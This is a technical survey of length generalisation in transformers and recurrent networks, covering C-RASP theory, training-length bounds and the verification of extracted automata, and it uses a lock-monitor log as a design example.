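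The learner considers only transformers whose internal computations stay the same when the whole input shifts along the context, so a solution can't depend on absolute position. The measure of complexity, called a regulariser, adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and this term:

$$
\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(p_1^\top K_{\ell,h}^\top Q_{\ell,h}\,p_j\bigr)^2
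$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K_{\ell,h}$ and $Q_{\ell,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Each squared number measures how strongly position alone affects attention between two tokens a given distance apart. A head that always attends three positions back needs a large value at only one distance, whatever the input length. A head that must attend half the input length back needs large values at more distances as inputs grow, so its penalty grows without limit.

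If the complexity stays bounded as $n$ grows, the learner chooses among finitely many underlying algorithms. Every incorrect algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once the training data include, for each incorrect algorithm, an input it gets wrong, only correct algorithms remain.

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add or subtract these counts, and compare the results. For example, a C-RASP program can carry out the counting test for balanced brackets of one type. The ideal learner extrapolates on every task that has a C-RASP program.

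Unlike RASP-L, C-RASP is defined precisely enough that one can prove a task has no program. Huang and colleagues proved this for parity and for a simple version of the flip-flop task. They also showed that whether a program exists can depend on the position code. A program can check whether a row of identical symbols has even length only if it has access to a repeating position pattern.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the learner fits every short string perfectly, that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length, and that training includes the regulariser, which ordinary training omits. Huang and colleagues note that standard starting weights tend to keep the position term small in wide networks, which may have a similar effect. C-RASP also assumes a fixed alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* describes an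 extension, C\*-RASP, that gives a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows, as it does with index hints, because longer inputs need more labels.

### C-RASP as a predictor

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of the 17 regular languages they tested, 13 have a C-RASP program, and the transformers extrapolated on exactly those 13. In an earlier study, LSTMs did well on all 17, so C-RASP reflects a limit of transformers rather than the general difficulty of a language.

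*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program without position information. The algorithm distinguishes the language of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* from the very similar language built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers extrapolated on the first but not the second.

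A running total that adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b* helps explain the difference. In the second language, the total is 1 after both *a* and *aab*, but another *a* can follow only the first. The network must therefore store whether the current block has already reached 2. Total counts can't supply this information because only some blocks reach 2. The network needs a bit that it can set and reset any number of times, as in the flip-flop task. In the first language, every block that goes below zero reaches −2 exactly once, so comparing the number of descents to −1 with the number of arrivals at −2 shows where the network is in the block.

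Yang and colleagues then trained transformers without a position code on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range on languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly on the others. However, these results are for the best seed. The researchers chose the network size and learning rate by accuracy on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 sets of starting weights per language to find five that fitted the training range. The experiment therefore supports using C-RASP to predict whether training can produce a transformer that extrapolates, but is weaker evidence of whether a single run will.

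### Answers that depend on a few tokens

The theory behind C-RASP requires a correct answer on every string. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, require only a low average error on longer strings. In their model, $k$ tokens determine the answer and the other tokens are independent background. They prove that a simplified form of attention extrapolates if $k$ does not grow with the input's length.

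For instance, finding what followed an earlier run of five letters depends only on the two copies of the run and the letter to retrieve, which total 11 tokens whether the string has 50 letters or 1,000. This helps explain how a transformer could copy random 1,000-letter strings by matching short runs, even though no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. Strings with repeats that disrupt this matching are rare, so they have little effect on average performance.

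The proof also assumes locality, which means roughly that the relevant tokens have nearby position numbers. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually untrue in practice. Giving matching tokens the same position number, as some addition methods do, removes the need for this assumption. In Golowich and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks, extrapolation improved steadily as they reduced $k$.

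Extrapolation does not require sparse dependence, since the majority task depends on every token and transformers extend it well to longer sequences. The model does not cover the flip-flop task, because any later write would change the answer, so the other tokens are not independent background.

### How long the training sequences must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't give that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even given an upper limit on their size.

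If such an algorithm existed, we could decide whether a program accepts at least one string by checking every string up to the calculated length. But the counts in a C-RASP program can represent unknown whole numbers, and comparisons between counts can enforce addition and multiplication. We can therefore write a program that accepts a string only if its counts solve a given polynomial equation. Checking whether that program accepts any string would tell us whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can determine that for every equation.

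This result already holds for programs with two levels of counting and for two-layer transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. It is a worst-case result, so a particular task may still need only short strings. Chen and colleagues (2025) earlier gave a computable bound for programs with one level of counting, such as majority.

Transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision also have a bound, but it can be exponential in the number of bits. With $p$ bits, such a network can check whether a string contains at least $2^p$ copies of a letter. For $p = 10$, this network and one that rejects everything give the same answer on every string shorter than 1,024 letters.

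For the same kind of transformer, Henry and colleagues worked out how the length and number of training strings trade off. If a network fits $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens from an alphabet of $s$ letters, then with high probability its error on longer strings is at most

$$
\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\bigr]
$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the networks. As it reads, a fixed-precision transformer passes through a series of stages and never returns to an earlier one. The number $C$ is an upper limit on the number of stages, and $a_C(K)$ is a lower limit on the chance that a random string reaches the last one. $\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

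With two letters and $C = 10$, this chance is 1 in 1,024 at $K = 10$ and 59% at $K = 20$. Doubling the length thus reduces the number of strings required by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again brings the chance close to 100% but cuts the number required by less than half.

Henry and colleagues checked this pattern with ordinary gradient-based training. In one task, the network had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string takes about 50 letters on average to include all 15, so very short strings are rarely positive examples. Training on longer strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed for test strings five times as long as those in training. The theorem's constants are too large to give useful numbers for real networks, and the theorem doesn't cover position codes or tasks such as majority.

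### When short data fix a recurrent rule

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove guarantees for recurrent networks of limited capacity when the true rule has the same form as the network. A linear network with one memory entry illustrates the idea. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, let

$$
h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad y_t = c\,h_t
$$

The first two outputs are $y_1 = cb\,x_1$ and $y_2 = cab\,x_1 + cb\,x_2$. Correct answers at these two lengths fix $cb$ and $cab$, and dividing $cab$ by $cb$ gives $a$ (as long as $cb$ is not zero). $a$ and $cb$ determine the output at every length. Another network could store different values in memory and give the same outputs, but its state would be a constant multiple of this network's state. Ahuja and Mansouri prove a similar linear relationship between the learned and true representations in several restricted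 architectures.

Their proofs assume unlimited training data, a learner that reaches the lowest possible error, and a network that can represent the true rule. The data must also be varied enough. In the example, if $x_1$ were always 0 in training, the learner could infer nothing about $a$ from the two outputs. The learner also receives the correct output after every token, the format in which LSTMs extrapolated best on modular sums.

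A similar argument applies to finite-state machines. If two machines with at most 10 states each agree on every string up to length 18, they agree on all strings. A machine that reports the parity of only the first 40 bits needs 81 states, because it has to count to 40. A learner limited to 10 states could not choose this rule, and the strings up to length 18 would be enough to identify true parity.

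Ahuja and Mansouri also prove guarantees for restricted transformers, linear recurrent models and networks that sum over their inputs. According to Huang and colleagues, the transformer result covers only one layer with linear attention instead of softmax. The paper therefore does not show that recurrent networks extrapolate better than transformers. Its guarantees for less restricted networks require more varied data and a learner that keeps the error low at every training length. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that such a learner is not practical to compute.

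### Ideal learners and gradient descent

The two bodies of theory suggest different questions about a task. The table compares the answers with the experiments in earlier sections.

| Task | Has a C-RASP program? | Is a fixed set of states enough? | Which extrapolated better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No | Yes | LSTM |
| Flip-flop | No | Yes | LSTM |
| Majority | Yes | No, the count grows | About equal |
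| Copying random letters | No | No | Transformer |
| Binary addition, plain format | No | No | Neither |

The answers match the results on parity, flip-flop and addition. The majority task shows that an LSTM can also use its memory as a counter. The copying task shows that a transformer can do well on most strings without a method that works on all of them.

The guarantees for recurrent networks are harder to apply to trained LSTMs. An LSTM with 256 memory cells has more than enough capacity to count to 40, so it could fit short strings perfectly with the wrong parity rule. Van Rossem and Saxe found that equivalent states tend to merge during training in a plain recurrent network, which may explain why training often finds the right rule anyway. But Lan and colleagues found with exact counters that gradient descent can also move away from a correct solution.

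*On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) gives an example of the gap between what training data could teach and what networks learn from it. Its networks were trained to start from a randomly chosen state of a finite-state machine, read up to 8 tokens and give the final state. An ideal learner could learn the whole transition table from one-token strings, but the networks overfitted, so the experimenters used strings of up to 40 tokens to choose which version of each network to keep. When trained on very short strings, the LSTM extrapolated less well to strings of up to 500 tokens than a linear recurrent model with the same state size.

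Buitrago Ruiz and Gu are more optimistic. They argue that simple changes to training should readily let recurrent models generalise to longer sequences, so researchers comparing new designs can focus on performance within the training range. Their evidence comes mainly from language modelling and from retrieving a few facts, so it does not extend to tasks that exceed the network's memory, such as copying a long text.

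## Choosing an architecture when inputs may exceed the training range

An electronic lock might record every event, such as someone locking it, someone unlocking it or the battery running low, in a log with no maximum length. One system must report after each entry whether the device is locked, and another must quote any earlier entry on request.

The first system, a monitor, needs one bit of memory however long the log grows, because only the latest lock or unlock entry matters. Its task is the flip-flop task, with lock and unlock entries as the writes. The quoting system must keep every entry, because the request comes after the log. A designer can therefore start by working out what the system has to remember.

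| What the system must retain | Example | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| One of a fixed set of states | Is the device locked? | Ordinary code or a recurrent network |
| A count that grows | How many times has someone unlocked it? | A counter in ordinary code |
| Any earlier entry | What did entry 4,127 say? | A stored log with a lookup, or attention |
| A state and earlier entries | Quote the entry that last changed the lock | Code with a stored log, or a hybrid network |

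If the entries have a fixed format, a few lines of code solve all four tasks exactly at every length. A network becomes useful when the entries are free text or when nobody can write down the rule.

### A guarantee for every length

A recurrent network can be provably correct on inputs of any length. Suppose that its hidden states fall into a finite number of regions, each matching one state of the correct machine. Three conditions are then enough:

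- The network starts in a region that matches the machine's starting state.
- From anywhere in a region, every input leads to a region that matches the machine's next state.
- The output is right everywhere in each region.

If the hidden state is in the right region after $t$ tokens, the second condition guarantees that it is in the right region after $t+1$. By induction, the network is correct at every length.

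A recurrent network with a single unit can meet these conditions for the lock:

$$
h_t = \tanh\bigl(3h_{t-1} + w(x_t)\bigr)
$$

Here $w$ is 6 for a lock entry, −6 for an unlock entry and 0 for anything else. A state from 0.9 to 1 means "locked", and a state from −1 to −0.9 means "unlocked". After a lock entry, the sum inside the tanh is at least 3 whatever the old state was, so the new state is at least 0.995. Similarly, after an unlock entry, the new state is at most −0.995. After any other entry, a locked state gives a sum between 2.7 and 3 and a new state between 0.991 and 0.995, which is still in the locked range. An unlocked state stays in the unlocked range in the same way.

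The proof allows for small errors in the weights or in rounding, because the state would still be above 0.9 even if an irrelevant entry added −1.2 to the sum.

A memory cell that leaks slightly has no such guarantee. Suppose each irrelevant entry changes the cell's value from $c$ to $0.999c - 0.0005$. Starting from 1, the value is still 0.86 after 100 such entries. After about 1,100, it falls below zero, and the monitor wrongly reports that the device is unlocked. This update maps no range of positive values into itself, so the second condition fails.

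The tanh unit is safe because its update is contractive (it brings nearby states closer together) within each region. In one step, it shrinks the locked range from a width of 0.1 to 0.004 while keeping the locked and unlocked ranges apart. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a related effect in linear updates, where rounding errors can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the updates preserve distances but stay bounded if they are contractive. However, a linear update that contracts in every direction also pulls the locked and unlocked states together, so the distinction between them is lost.

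### Finding the regions in a trained network

In a trained network, the designer first has to find the regions. The designer can't check the hidden states one by one because there can be too many of them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that a recurrent network whose state consists of $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite-state machine with up to $2^{kD}$ states. For 256 numbers of 32 bits each, this maximum is a number with 2,467 digits.

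Testing every short string doesn't solve the problem either. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that an ideal learner can identify a machine with $c$ states from strings of up to $2c - 2$ tokens, but for a machine the size of the network, this length is far too large to test exhaustively.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for a much smaller machine that behaves like the network. They used L\*, an algorithm that proposes a machine after observing how the network classifies selected strings. To check each proposal, they built a second machine by dividing the network's hidden states into coarse regions and tracking the transitions between them. When the two machines classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. The result either corrected the proposal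 or showed that a region needed splitting.

The method worked well on simple rules, recovering the exact language that the network had trained on in 36 of 54 experiments with GRUs and LSTMs. It also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method found within seconds that the network accepted some strings with no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. The method could not find a small machine that matched this network. Weiss and colleagues report that extraction usually became slow and produced large machines when a network had not learned its rule.

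A successful extraction does not prove that the extracted machine matches the network, because the two machines can agree with each other while both differ from the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks a chosen property instead of the network's whole behaviour. It combines tests of the network with model checking, which examines every reachable state of a machine. For the lock, a useful property would be that the monitor never reports "unlocked" immediately after a lock entry.

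*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports that all the recurrent networks tested learned short strings but only some handled long ones. It also notes that thoroughly comparing a network with the automaton extracted from it is difficult because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports perfect agreement between automata and networks, but on small benchmark languages.

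*Differentiable Exact Learning* came closer to a full proof. Its method grouped nearby hidden states and made the groups smaller whenever the same input led from one group to conflicting destinations. In one case, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 sample runs. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then generated proofs that eight extracted machines were correct at every length, and the researchers checked the proofs. The tasks were addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines.

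These proofs apply to the network itself only under further assumptions. For machines extracted by grouping states, the assumption is that further runs would not change the machine. For a second type of network, it is that the hidden state always stays close to the intended one. Experiments support both assumptions, but neither has been proved. For the tanh unit, the calculation with ranges does prove that the state stays where it should.

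*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a tool that searches for such ranges automatically. It looks for limits on each memory value that hold at the start and that every further step preserves. The older method copies the network for each step of the input. On one 180-step problem, the new tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while the older method had not finished after 24 hours.

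On six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, the tool proved 67% of 2,850 statements about inputs of 2 to 20 steps. The rest were inconclusive. Its bounds widen with every step, so it proved less on longer inputs. A guarantee for every length usually needs fixed bounds, such as the range from 0.9 to 1. Jacoby and colleagues tested only plain recurrent networks and left LSTMs to future work.

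Counting is harder because each count needs its own region, and no finite set of regions is enough. The LSTM counters that drifted on long bracket strings could not meet the conditions above.

### What is provable about transformers

A transformer has no single state that each token updates, so this induction does not apply to it directly. Henry and colleagues prove a different guarantee for transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding. If two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. That length depends on the networks' size, their precision and the number of different tokens.

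These transformers never return to an earlier stage, so the guarantee helps with questions such as "Has anyone ever forced the lock?", whose answer can change from no to yes but never back. It does not help with a lock monitor, which has to return to "locked" after "unlocked" any number of times, because such a transformer cannot do that at every length.

More expressive transformers are harder to analyse. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for some of them. It also cites a proof that, when each attention head selects a single token, deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer's description. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few studies address the verification of transformers, and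 general positive results have yet to be explored.

Recurrent networks lose their advantage in verification when they control an unlimited external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* includes a proof that no algorithm can calculate, for every such system, a test length sufficient to establish correctness. Its proofs of correctness therefore rely on the structure of particular machines rather than on testing.

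### Tests for unseen lengths

Most trained networks have to be evaluated by testing rather than proof. A generator that follows the lock's rule can produce correctly labeled logs of any length. Suppose the training logs have up to 500 entries, and about one entry in ten locks or unlocks the device. The following tests separate the effects of length, distance, and the density of changes.

| Test log | Entries | Entries since the last change | Possible cause of a failure |
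|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with familiar gaps | 50,000 | 10 | New positions or a drifting state |
| Familiar length, long gap | 500 | 450 | A leaking memory, or attention to recent entries |
| Familiar length, dense changes | 500 | 1 | Attention spread over old changes |
| Long, with a single change | 50,000 | 49,999 | Any of these |

If the log also records nested events, such as one maintenance session inside another, nesting depth needs its own test, because LSTMs performed much better on long strings of brackets when the depth stayed within the training range.

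Random logs rarely contain the most difficult cases, so *Differentiable Exact Learning* tested random sums and also every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s took about 50 million steps, and successful controllers got every step right. For the lock, comparable tests would be a million identical battery warnings, or a log of only locking and unlocking.

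The evaluation metric should reflect how the system will be used. Exact-match accuracy is the right measure if a single wrong report could do harm. How long an error lasts also matters. If a log records "locked" or "unlocked", a monitor that has the state wrong recovers at the next change. If the log records only "button pressed", and each press reverses the lock, the monitor has to track whether the number of presses is odd or even (parity), and after one mistake its reports stay wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

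Delétang and colleagues reported the best seed's score, but a designer also needs to know how often training succeeds. The exact network to be deployed then needs its own tests, because further training can damage its performance on long inputs. If the designer uses long inputs to choose between versions of the network, the final test needs new and preferably longer ones.

If a network makes no errors on 3,000 independent logs, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of logs from the same generator. This bound does not apply to logs longer than those tested or to kinds of log that the generator never produces.

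Results from Ebrahimi and colleagues show why tests should go well beyond the training range. They trained an LSTM on running sums modulo 100 and presented the strings in order of length. There are so many short strings that 16 million examples reached only length 4. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LSTM scored 0.95 at length 10 but 0.16 at length 20 and 0.05 at length 40. When the training strings were spread evenly over lengths up to 20, it scored 0.99 at length 40.

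### Alternatives to a new architecture

Training on longer inputs is the most direct alternative, and it can help more than using a larger model. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed at 20 digits. Training on 30-digit numbers let models add 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more training examples made little difference.

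The best training length also depends on how many training tokens are available. Henry and colleagues give a formula, for the transformers in their theory, that divides a fixed number of tokens between more strings and longer strings. With two kinds of token and a guarantee that needs strings of at least 10 tokens, the formula gives a recommended maximum length of 39. An unbounded log will eventually exceed any training length, so longer training inputs don't help with it. The flip-flop experiments showed that rare patterns also need separate coverage.

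Splitting the log works well for the monitor. A transformer can read 500 entries, output the state, and receive that state as the first entry of the next block, so it never reads more than 501 entries at once. In effect, this turns the transformer into a recurrent network that updates once per block. Splitting works whenever a short summary contains everything that later blocks need. No such summary exists for the quoting system, so it has to keep the blocks and an index to them.

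A program can often handle the part of the task that depends on length. If a log records a lock's changes in free text, a network can label each entry as "lock", "unlock" or "other", and code can store the latest change. The network then reads one entry at a time, so the log's length doesn't affect it. To quote an entry, a network can turn the request into a lookup, and a program can insert the stored text word for word. This avoids copying errors, although the network can still misread the request and look up the wrong entry.

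A small network can also learn to operate an external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* trained one controller with 4,335 parameters on 75 recorded runs of five programs, with inputs of up to five symbols. The controller then ran those programs and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested. Training required a record of every correct action, which is easy to produce for a known procedure but may not exist for other tasks.

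Refusing long inputs is a reasonable last resort for the quoting system. Ordinary code should count the tokens and enforce the limit, since the model may be unreliable at the lengths that should be refused. The code should also limit whatever else causes failures, which may be nesting depth or the distance to the last change. A monitor cannot stop when its log becomes too long, but it can read the lock's position from a sensor and restart from a known state.

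### Evidence from deployed language models

Users of large language models sometimes call a loss of accuracy in long contexts "context rot". Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this may happen partly because transformers need more training data as sequences get longer. Their experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, so this explanation is only a hypothesis about deployed models.

Comparing two commercial models on long documents would provide little evidence about architecture, because differences in size, training data, context length or access to tools could explain any gap. Such comparisons also provide almost no evidence about LSTMs, since most commercial models are transformers or hybrids. Matched pairs such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid allow a better comparison of architectures, but they provide little evidence about extrapolation because both models were trained on long texts.

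Testing a single model can measure the effect of length more cleanly. Wen and colleagues did this by adding irrelevant paragraphs to questions the model already answered correctly. Moving the useful paragraphs while keeping the total length fixed would separate the effect of length from that of distance. Such tests help a designer find a safe length limit for that model, but they do not identify which part of the model causes the failures.

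An evaluation should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 80% of questions about a long document, gets 95% of those right, and refuses the rest, counting refusals as errors gives it a score of 76%, the same as a model that answers everything and is wrong 24% of the time. For many uses the first model is much safer, because it gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions.

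### The cost of using an LSTM

An LSTM's slow training matters most for large models. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that inefficient training has limited the use of recurrent networks, and Jelassi and colleagues had to make their LSTM much smaller than their transformers.

A lock monitor is a much smaller problem. One LSTM layer solved the flip-flop task in every run. The designer can also provide the correct state after each entry, and LSTMs learned running sums from the fewest examples when trained in that format. The resources needed for training are unlikely to determine the choice of architecture for such a monitor.

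Another option is a linear recurrent network with a full matrix for each token. In tests on running sums by Ebrahimi and colleagues, such a network was perfect or nearly perfect at twice the maximum training length in every setting. It scored 1.00 even on the sums modulo 100 where the LSTM had trained only on very short strings. Full matrices may still require too many computing resources for large language models.

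Weak recall is a more serious limit than slow training, and both the LSTM and the linear network have it. Both failed at twice the training length when they had to write out the running sums after reading the whole input. A system that must both track the lock and quote the log can still use a small recurrent network to track the lock's state if it stores the log entries outside that network.
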